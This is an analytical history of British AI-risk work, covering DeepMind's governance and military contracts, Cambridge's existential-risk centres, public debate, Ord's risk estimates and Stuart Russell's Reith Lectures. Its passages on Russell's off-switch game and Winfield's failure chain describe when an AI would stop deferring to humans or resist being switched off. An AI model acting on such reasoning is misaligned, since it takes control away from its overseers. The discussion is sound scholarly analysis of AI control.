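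Hassabis had changed his mind about method as well. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted a "trustless" guarantee of safety, one that didn't depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to build "real trust" and keep a seat at the table, so that he could help to decide what to do when a safety problem came up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* records that Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also to his rivals and his estranged co-founder. The book is therefore a good guide to what Hassabis thinks he was doing. His change of method may have been a considered judgement, but it was also convenient, because he had just lost the negotiation.

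Competition then tied DeepMind more closely to its owner. In November 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told a TIME journalist that he would advocate "*not* moving fast and breaking things". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told Mallaby in the months after ChatGPT's release that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn" and that this was "wartime".

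### What became of the military condition

Google loosened its limits on military work in stages.

| Year | Source of the rule | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Terms of DeepMind's sale | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Military work, except weapons mainly intended to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms |
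| 2025 | Revised AI Principles | No specific ban on weapons or surveillance; benefits must substantially outweigh harms |
| 2026 | Contract with the Pentagon | Any lawful governmental purpose, including classified work |

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company gave up the contract. Its 2018 principles were weaker than DeepMind's condition, though they looked like a gain for critics of military AI. Fortune (2018) noted that Pichai still expected to work with the military on areas such as cybersecurity and training, and that the wording left unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Hassabis separately signed a pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

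By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry, through its cloud computing service. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter that May asking the company to end military access and set up a new body to prevent it. Google replied that its contract with Israel was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Neither answer restored the 2014 condition, which had covered customers' use of the technology as well as DeepMind's own designs. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its requests, according to TIME's sources.

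In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked him whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democracies could not take victory for granted, and that anybody could now download AI models nearly as good as the best private ones. He also said "Nothing's changed about our principles", explaining that the company had always weighed benefits against harms.

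Hassabis's first argument is a serious reason for a company to help a democratic government defend itself, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing had changed, since Google had deleted two prohibitions. The argument from open models is weaker. If a military can get nearly the same thing elsewhere, Google's refusal would do little harm to defence, and the same reasoning would excuse a company from almost any restraint. Hassabis did not explain how the term in the 2014 contract ended.

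On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and confirmed the deal in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had refused similar terms in February, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

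Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a 25-page alternative with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. Turner says that Hassabis passed it to policy staff and that the senior staff never replied. Turner left in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned later in the year. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over the company's current military contracts rather than a speculative AI apocalypse.

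Other staff in London turned to trade unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want Google to restore its 2018 commitment, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The ethics body would be much like the one DeepMind's founders negotiated when they sold the company twelve years earlier. The 98% vote that the union announced in May covered only its own members at DeepMind. At the start of December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described an upcoming ballot of the roughly 1,200 staff in the London office.

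### Did the founders' concern make a difference?

Some people think safety shaped DeepMind from the start, and some evidence supports them. Legg published his warnings before there was anything to sell, and the founders spent years trying to give up some of their own control as well as Google's. A company that used safety only for publicity would have had little reason to negotiate in private for a board on which it held three of nine votes. The founders' concern also affected what DeepMind studied and whom it hired, including a technical safety team.

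Turner argues the opposite, that the founders' commitments never constrained Google. He calls DeepMind a failed experiment in corporate governance and asks what Hassabis has achieved by having a say in Google's decisions if he could not win one binding limit in the Pentagon contract. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check that, which is a drawback of relying on a trusted insider. Turner had lost the argument inside the company and has reason to judge it harshly, but the wording of the contract supports his main point.

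Turner's evidence mostly concerns military use, and a company can sell AI to an army while doing good research on keeping AI under human control. The collapse of the 2015 board and of Project Mario is more damaging, because both concerned control of AGI itself. In every case Google was free to let the safeguard lapse, and it did so once keeping it went against its interests. The promise to stay in London survived because it continued to suit Google, which gained a large research centre in a city where it could hire scientists from British and European universities. Britain kept a leading AI company whose founders talked openly about human extinction.

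The safety research and the founders' warnings have continued. In 2026 Legg and Hassabis helped launch the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, including one on monitoring an AI's written reasoning for signs of deception. According to a disclaimer on its website, the essays should not be taken as Google's official view. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that in August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the unit and reports to Pichai.

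## What did Cambridge add from 2012?

Cambridge brought well-known scientists into the study of existential risk, connected the subject with biology, law and climate research, and later employed one of the field's sharpest critics. The university announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, but the centre had no research team until the autumn of 2015.

The idea began in the summer of 2011, when Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who also backed DeepMind. Price recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) that Tallinn told him he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price knew the argument about an intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone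 from the software business. He also knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, and thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn.

The three had formed the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk by June 2012, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), and the University of Cambridge announced the centre five months later. Price admitted to the university's press office that the subject could sound like science fiction. He thought this made matters worse, because fear of ridicule might keep people from studying a real danger, and he hoped Cambridge would give the subject "prominence and academic respectability".

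Price's own case for concern starts from the human brain. It has to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and evolve in small steps from what came before, so its abilities are partly an accident of biology. Those abilities explain why people dominate the planet, and they have stayed much the same for thousands of years. Engineers work under different limits, so machines may one day do what brains do, faster and better. That would start to change the most important constant in human history, and Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through it well.

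Price argued that even if computers can never have minds like ours, they could be dangerous because of what they control. An automated furniture factory, for example, could seize resources that people need without being able to do philosophy. He also asked doubters at what level of intelligence between fish and humans machines would have to stop, and what biology could do beyond that point that no machine could. These are good answers to the claim that human-level machines are impossible, but they don't show when such machines will arrive or that the result would be bad. Price conceded that he had seen no strong case for the pessimism Tallinn had expressed in the taxi. But he agreed with Tallinn, who compared precautions to wearing a seat belt even when a crash is unlikely.

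### Three years without researchers

At the time of the announcement, CSER had no premises or long-term funding. Price asked FHI for help, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took on much of the work. Ó hÉigeartaigh had a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin and had managed research programmes and administration for Bostrom since 2011. According to his CV, FHI grew from 5 full-time staff to 16 while he was there.

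In January 2013 the two institutes applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, "A New Science of Existential Risk". Bostrom, Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta led the bid, which passed two rounds but failed in the last. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that he would expect to hire a full team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded, so the rejection set the centre back about a year and a half.

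Cambridge's humanities and social science research centre, CRASSH, agreed to house CSER in the meantime, and a gift from Tallinn paid FHI for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. When Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, interviewed him for *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), the founders all had other full-time jobs, Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing his time on CSER from 30% to 80%, and no research programme had begun. He became executive director that October and left Oxford the following April.

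CSER advertised its first research posts in March 2015. According to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for supporters, the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. He also wrote that most of its grants would not pay for administrators, that the early ones leaned towards philosophy and social science, and that all of them would run out by September 2018.

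The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) initially relied on its founders' reputations. Stephen Hawking joined its advisory board, and the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* records that the German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in October 2013. That led to a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014, a year before CSER had a research team.

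### A second centre, for AI

Tallinn's worry about AI had led to CSER's founding, but in the summer of 2016 only one of its seven researchers below the directors, Yang Liu, worked mainly on AI. Liu studied how decision theory, the theory of rational choice, applies to advanced machines. Most of the new money for AI went to a separate body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI).

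Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price developed the proposal at CSER, with CRASSH's help, for a competition run by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In December 2015 the trust awarded £10 million over ten years. Price directed the centre from Cambridge, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, counted the grant's length among its main benefits, because talented people could now expect lasting careers in the field.

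CFI studied both the ethics of AI already in use and the long-term risks of machines more capable than people, subjects that usually had separate researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh promised that the centre would have long-term safety "at its core" and a broader remit than CSER's work on superintelligence. When Hawking opened it in October 2016, its first projects included work on regulating autonomous weapons and on trust and transparency. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* also mentions AI's effects on democracy.

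There are good reasons to study present-day and distant AI problems together. Someone who works out how a soldier can keep meaningful control of a weapon that picks its own targets learns something about controlling stronger systems, and can test the answer on existing machines. A broad remit also gave computer scientists who found superintelligence far-fetched a reason to join. But present-day problems already have data, journals and worried ministries, so they tend to crowd out distant ones. None of the four project titles that the university published at the launch mentions catastrophe or superintelligence.

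### How Cambridge differed from Oxford

The two universities shared people as well as grants. In 2015 Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh set up a joint Strategic AI Research Centre, and Bostrom advised CSER's largest project. But FHI had started with many subjects and moved towards AI, while CSER had started with AI and broadened. In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER concentrated on human-made dangers because natural ones are so rare. The last volcanic eruption that came close to wiping out humanity happened some 70,000 years ago. He was already losing sleep over nuclear war and climate change, but he called AI "something of an x factor" that was not yet a danger on that scale but might become one in 20 to 50 years.

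FHI's best-known work came from philosophers and mathematicians reasoning from first principles. CSER relied more on experts in other fields, through horizon-scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new dangers) and structured expert elicitation. In a typical elicitation, specialists estimate a risk separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own, so that no single confident expert determines the result. The method suits questions with little data, but it is limited to what the experts already know.

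Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER also proposed classifying catastrophes by the vital system that fails, the way the failure spreads and the reasons people don't prevent the catastrophe. A nuclear war and a huge volcanic eruption could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, so the same emergency food supply would help after either. AI fits the scheme less well, because a capable machine working against people could choose which system to attack.

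Both groups sought out officials. In 2014, FHI researchers wrote a brief on technological risk at the British government's request, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed a case study to the Chief Scientific Adviser's report for that year. CSER researchers also helped to create a cross-party group of MPs and peers on future generations, and ran its secretariat for the first year. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the national assessment of university research, also claims a "significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. Universities write such submissions to win funding and support them with letters from friendly partners, so the claims about influence are probably generous. The parliamentary group is firmer evidence of influence, since its coordinator said it would not exist without CSER's research.

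Relations with the host university differed too. FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, whereas CRASSH existed to bring disciplines together. By 2016 CSER was working or in discussions with Cambridge groups in synthetic biology, food security, conservation, machine learning and international law. Ó hÉigeartaigh still complained, in *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, of the internal workload that came with "a new, unusual centre in an old traditional university". Oxford closed FHI in April 2024 after years of friction with the faculty, while the Cambridge centres stayed open.

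### Two arguments about AI

CSER and FHI produced the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that researchers should think harder about misuse before publishing some of their results. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, which is the same reasoning that justifies wearing a seat belt.

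An accident with a 1% chance of killing 8,000 people has an expected death toll of 80. An event that would kill all eight billion people is a million times worse, so it has the same expected toll if its probability is a million times smaller, or one in a hundred million. Price thought commentators on AI kept forgetting this. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* had run an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Calling extinction unlikely does not meet Price's standard, because a 1% chance is also unlikely.

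The principle is sound, but it is hard to apply to AI because nobody can measure probabilities that small for an event without precedent. It also applies to any imagined catastrophe that nobody can rule out. Two younger researchers, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge, had already asked whether the field should take risks seriously when they rest on thought experiments.

### *Democratising Risk*

On 28 December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER posted *Democratising Risk* online (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argued that one narrow outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being overall) and strong longtermism (the view that the far future can matter more than anything else when people choose how to act).

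Together, these beliefs can justify giving the future almost any degree of priority. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate, low by the field's standards, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp objected mainly to how existential catastrophe was defined. Bostrom's definition included a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, used a looser definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and proposed that people first make the world safe and then work out together what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can tell whether humanity's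 potential is safe before deciding what it is. They accepted that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, and suggested studying that separately from the ethics of ideal futures.

Cremer and Kemp pointed out that Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the coming century but recommended research on aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Scholars in the same field readily supported bans on dangerous biological research. Cremer and Kemp suspected that scholars treated the two differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future they wanted and engineered viruses are not. A simpler explanation is that companies expect to make fortunes from AI, which makes a ban harder to achieve. Scholars may therefore doubt that a ban would work, but that is a poor reason not to study one.

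They also argued that a field with such ambitions should not depend on a few billionaires or on Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of the field's money came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some people had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

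Several grantmakers replied within days. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, offered to fund more criticism of its ideas, and another funder promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. These promises address the charge that funders retaliate against critics better than the charge that researchers depend on them. A young researcher who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not the funder would punish anyone. The only public evidence of pressure on Cremer and Kemp is their own account.

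Other readers criticized the argument itself. One thought the paper covered too many subjects, asserted more than it proved, and passed over the difficulty of representing future people in a democracy. That last omission is serious, since today's voters may neglect people who can't vote yet. Some thought the paper was unfair to Bostrom, whose essay discussed mass surveillance as a possible response to very dangerous technologies but also listed its dangers. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this objection, and noted that he published the essay in a policy journal and promoted it to a wide audience.

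Some critics denied that a dominant approach existed. Cremer and Kemp had supported the claim that one did by counting 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers and 24 for one that offered an alternative. The gap is partly due to age, since Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013 and the alternative from 2018. CSER's broader work also weakens the claim, though Cremer and Kemp replied that such alternatives had few readers and had not produced a new definition of existential risk.

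The paper came out as a book chapter in September 2024. By then many more people supported delaying AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that CSER had advised, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

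## How did AI risk reach British public figures and the press?

Until 2014, people who feared superintelligence mostly talked to one another. That year the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking brought the subject to a mass audience, first in a newspaper article and then in a BBC interview.

In May 2014 the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They tied it to *Transcendence*, a new film in which Johnny Depp played a scientist with a vision of superhuman machines. They wrote that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and job losses in the medium term. They doubted whether anyone could control AI at all in the long term, based on Good's argument about machines that improve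 themselves.

They added their own analogy, comparing AI to aliens who send word that they will arrive in a few decades. People would not simply promise to leave the lights on for the aliens, but the writers thought the world was treating AI in roughly that way. The analogy illustrates the need to prepare for something whose character nobody knows, but it is weaker on the arrival itself, because aliens would come whatever people did, while people decide whether to build AI.

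The four scientists complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, including FHI and CSER. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted in its announcement that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on CSER's advisory board. CSER's own research was still being planned.

In the December interview, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking was asked about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to guess his next word. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. Like Good, he did not address whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder. Hawking had no special knowledge of AI, and the argument spread much more because of his fame than because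 of its content. For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and was betting that AI would do good. Even Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades, and he conceded that people could not know whether it would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out between the article and the interview. *AI*, a University of Oxford case study for the national assessment of university research, reports that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages by the end of 2020. The university also claimed that the book had reached over seven million people. That figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. One person can watch a talk twice or stop after a minute, and most viewers never read the book.

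Technology billionaires gave Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* its best publicity. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) quoted Bill Gates, who highly recommended it, and Elon Musk, who wrote that "we need to be super careful with AI". Ough recounts that Sam Altman, a year before he co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The endorsements made the book famous, but they are weak evidence that its argument is right, and Musk's support later embarrassed FHI.

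Academic reviewers were respectful. Thorn, in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, called the book "systematic and scholarly" and thought its subject very important if its arguments were correct. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, was also sympathetic, and joined FHI the following year. The American economist Robin Hanson was the most useful critic of the fast takeoff. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills, so it can't be improved in one place. Inventors around the world improve those skills separately, and he thought one project was unlikely to outpace them all combined. To answer Hanson, a defender of Bostrom needs a general learning method that improves most skills at once. Large neural networks have since partly provided one, although several companies have them.

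Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom and others treated a political danger as a technical one. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, supposed that engineers had solved alignment and that every machine faithfully served its company. The earnings that all companies together keep are

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where *F* is output, *wL* is wages, *iK* is what owners receive, *δK* is wear on equipment and *g* is tax. Companies that keep more can invest more, so they crowd out the rest. With very advanced AI and no government restraint, competition pushes wages, owners' income and taxes towards the lowest level at which the companies can still operate. People would then end up with almost nothing, rich shareholders included, although no machine had disobeyed anyone. The conclusion depends on governments that never intervene,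 which few have ever been. But the example does show that a technical solution to alignment would leave open the question of whose goals the machines serve.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organisers, four of whom worked in London: DeepMind's three founders and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College. Jaan Tallinn and CSER helped fund and organise the conference. Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sandberg, Armstrong and Toby Ord all attended.

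The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so that researchers could speak freely about a subject that might make them look foolish. On the Sunday evening, Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel. Good's paper on the idea had appeared fifty years earlier, and the audience now included some of the most senior people in AI. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became one of Musk's co-founders at OpenAI, also took part.

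The participants then published a very mild open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter contains no reference to extinction or superintelligence. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey drafted the attached list of research topics, which starts with AI's effect on the economy.

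The letter's mild wording attracted signatures. CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 on 11 January, including those of Hawking and all three CSER founders, and Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) put the later total above 8,000. Both Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, signed it. A signature therefore shows only that someone thought safety research worthwhile. Belfield, who worked at CSER, calls the conference a landmark, which seems fair because leading AI researchers had rarely supported such work publicly before.

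British newspapers and broadcasters wanted a stronger story than the open letter offered. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, nearly reversed the aim of the signatories, who wanted more research of a particular kind. Under the subheading "Rampant AI", its reporter added Hawking's remark from the month before about the end of the human race. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed thirteen outlets that had covered the letter, including the Independent and the Telegraph.

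Hawking later took a more balanced view. When he opened CFI on 19 October 2016, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. According to the transcript published by the University of Cambridge, he also hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty, and feared that it might develop a will that conflicts with people's. He recalled the calls for research that he and others had made in 2014 and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me". He died in March 2018.

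### The British sceptics

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex who had worked on AI since the 1970s, spoke at the same launch. She had signed the open letter and advised both Cambridge centres, but she worried about a different danger, that people would use AI uncritically and overlook its limitations. Such use can kill patients even without superintelligence, for example when a hospital trusts a poor diagnostic program.

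Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, made the sceptical case in the Observer in August 2014. He argued that a catastrophe would require a chain of events. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, and it would have to understand its own workings and use that understanding to make itself superintelligent. The superintelligent AI would then have to start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield thought this improbable, though not impossible.

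If each of the five links has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%; if each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. The chain therefore lowers the estimate, but by Price's seat-belt standard even 3% is far too high to ignore. The links also depend on one another, because a machine clever enough to pass the third is better able to stop people from switching it off. The chain doesn't need every link either, since human engineers could make the improvements.

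Luciano Floridi, then a professor of philosophy at Oxford, denied in 2016 that current AI would lead to human-level intelligence. He compared progress in AI to climbing a tree, which takes the climber higher but is not a step towards the Moon. He argued that machines succeed because engineers break tasks into pieces that need no understanding, as a dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. Bostrom's argument, however, concerns what a machine can do, and a machine without understanding might still plan better than people. Floridi's case also rested on each program doing one job. General-purpose language models have weakened it, because one system now does many jobs that used to need separate programs.

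Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who later took a chair at Cambridge, wrote the most technical British criticism of *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence depends on prediction, and that uncertainty grows so fast that extra computing power soon stops helping. For example, if the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence would meet the same limit, so Lawrence expected intelligence to level off, perhaps far above that of humans.

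Lawrence also objected to the idea of a machine that keeps making paperclips because it can't be certain it has made enough. He argued that a sensible agent holds back when it is unsure what to do, and that a machine pursuing a simple goal so crudely would fall short of humans and not deserve to be called superintelligent. His earlier point limits how godlike a machine could be, but a machine only needs to predict better than its opponents to beat them, and ten extra days of foresight could be a great advantage. His point about holding back is right for an agent that loses little by waiting and a lot by making mistakes, but an agent that cares only about paperclips loses nothing by making more. The dispute is about whether an intelligent machine must have rich and sometimes conflicting goals, as people do, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

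Lawrence was worried about companies that already used personal data to predict people's behaviour, and he thought talk of Armageddon drew attention away from them. FHI invited him to give a seminar on his criticisms.

Wilks blamed science fiction for reviving the idea. Science fiction certainly helped to get the subject into the newspapers, as with the *Transcendence* article. The influence also ran the other way, since Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*.

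### One in six

Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, as the first Covid lockdowns began. It gives his personal estimate for each existential risk over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats his warnings that the numbers are neither objective nor precise, and are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
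|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 82%, so the total risk is nearly 18%, or roughly one in six. AI accounts for more than half of that. Without AI, the total would be about one in eleven.

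Ord started his AI estimate from the view of the expert community, which he summarised as an even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century. His figure of one in ten then implies a one in five chance that such machines, if they arrive, permanently take control of the future from humans. Surveys at least loosely support the even chance, but nothing comparable supports the one in five, which is Ord's judgement of how hard alignment is and how well people will respond. He allowed that each of his risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. Raising the AI estimate alone to 30% would bring his total to more than a third.

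A reviewer for the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an American free-market group, found Ord's account of natural risks rigorous, but wrote that anyone who announces a one in six chance of the world soon ending "has not a clue what he's talking about". This slightly misstates Ord's claim, since his figure includes disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery. The contrast with natural risks is fair, because humans have survived those for about 2,000 centuries and no such record exists for AI. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping humans out in each century, the odds against lasting so long would be about 500 million to one, so the natural risk must be much lower.

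Ord's defenders argue that a government must assume some probability when deciding how much to spend on a risk, and that refusing to name one usually means treating it as zero. They read his numbers as a ranking, with AI above engineered viruses and far above asteroids. Ord added that a sceptic who puts the AI risk at one in a hundred should still make it a global priority. This is a good defence of making estimates, but people tend to remember "one in six" and forget the warnings. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the related worry that readers will anchor on Ord's figures, in which case later estimates that match them would be weak confirmation. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, cited Ord at the United Nations in 2021.

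### Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures

Late in 2021 Stuart Russell, who was born in England and teaches at Berkeley, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual radio series that began in 1948. He gave four lectures under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. One was about weapons and one about jobs, and in the other two he explained why he thought AI researchers had been building the wrong kind of machine.

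In what Russell calls the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a more capable machine will do more damage to whatever is missing. Russell imagined asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a fast chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. He saw a mild form of the problem in social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks can get more of them by making users' tastes more predictable.

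Stuart Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. His group at Berkeley had used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why this uncertainty would make such a machine accept being switched off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action. It believes there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

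- If it acts without asking, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The machine therefore does best to leave its owner in control of the off-switch. Unlike Armstrong's indifferent machine, it has a reason to protect the switch, because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks.

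That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain, or thinks its owner is a poor judge. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*, which falls below 4 once *e* passes 30%. A machine that knew people's preferences better than they did would have no use for the switch, but one that was wrongly confident of knowing them would be dangerous. Russell also has to explain how to combine the preferences of billions of people who disagree, and how to stop a machine from changing preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He acknowledged such difficulties. The largest practical difficulty is that the way companies train modern language models gives nobody a direct way to set what the model is uncertain about.

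### Did the coverage change minds?

Oxford's case study reports that "dozens of people" publicly said *Superintelligence* had changed their view of AI. That is very few compared with the 250,000 copies sold, and people who change their minds are more likely to post about it than people who don't. The evidence is better for a few influential readers. The chief executive of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, named the book among his reasons for taking the risk seriously.

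Polls show that the fear was common in Britain soon after Hawking's interview. In a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, published in March 2016, 36% of people thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Without results for the same question from before 2014, it is impossible to tell how much of that fear came from Hawking and how much from decades of films. Researchers at CFI, led by Stephen Cave, later surveyed a representative sample of the British public and found that a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Of the eight ideas about AI that the researchers described, the idea that it would become more powerful than people was among the best known, behind those about automation. Most respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed.

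## How did effective altruism steer people into AI safety?

Effective altruism started in Oxford as an effort to get people to give more to the world's poor. By 2016 its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, ranked AI as the most pressing problem in the world and was helping graduates into jobs in AI safety.

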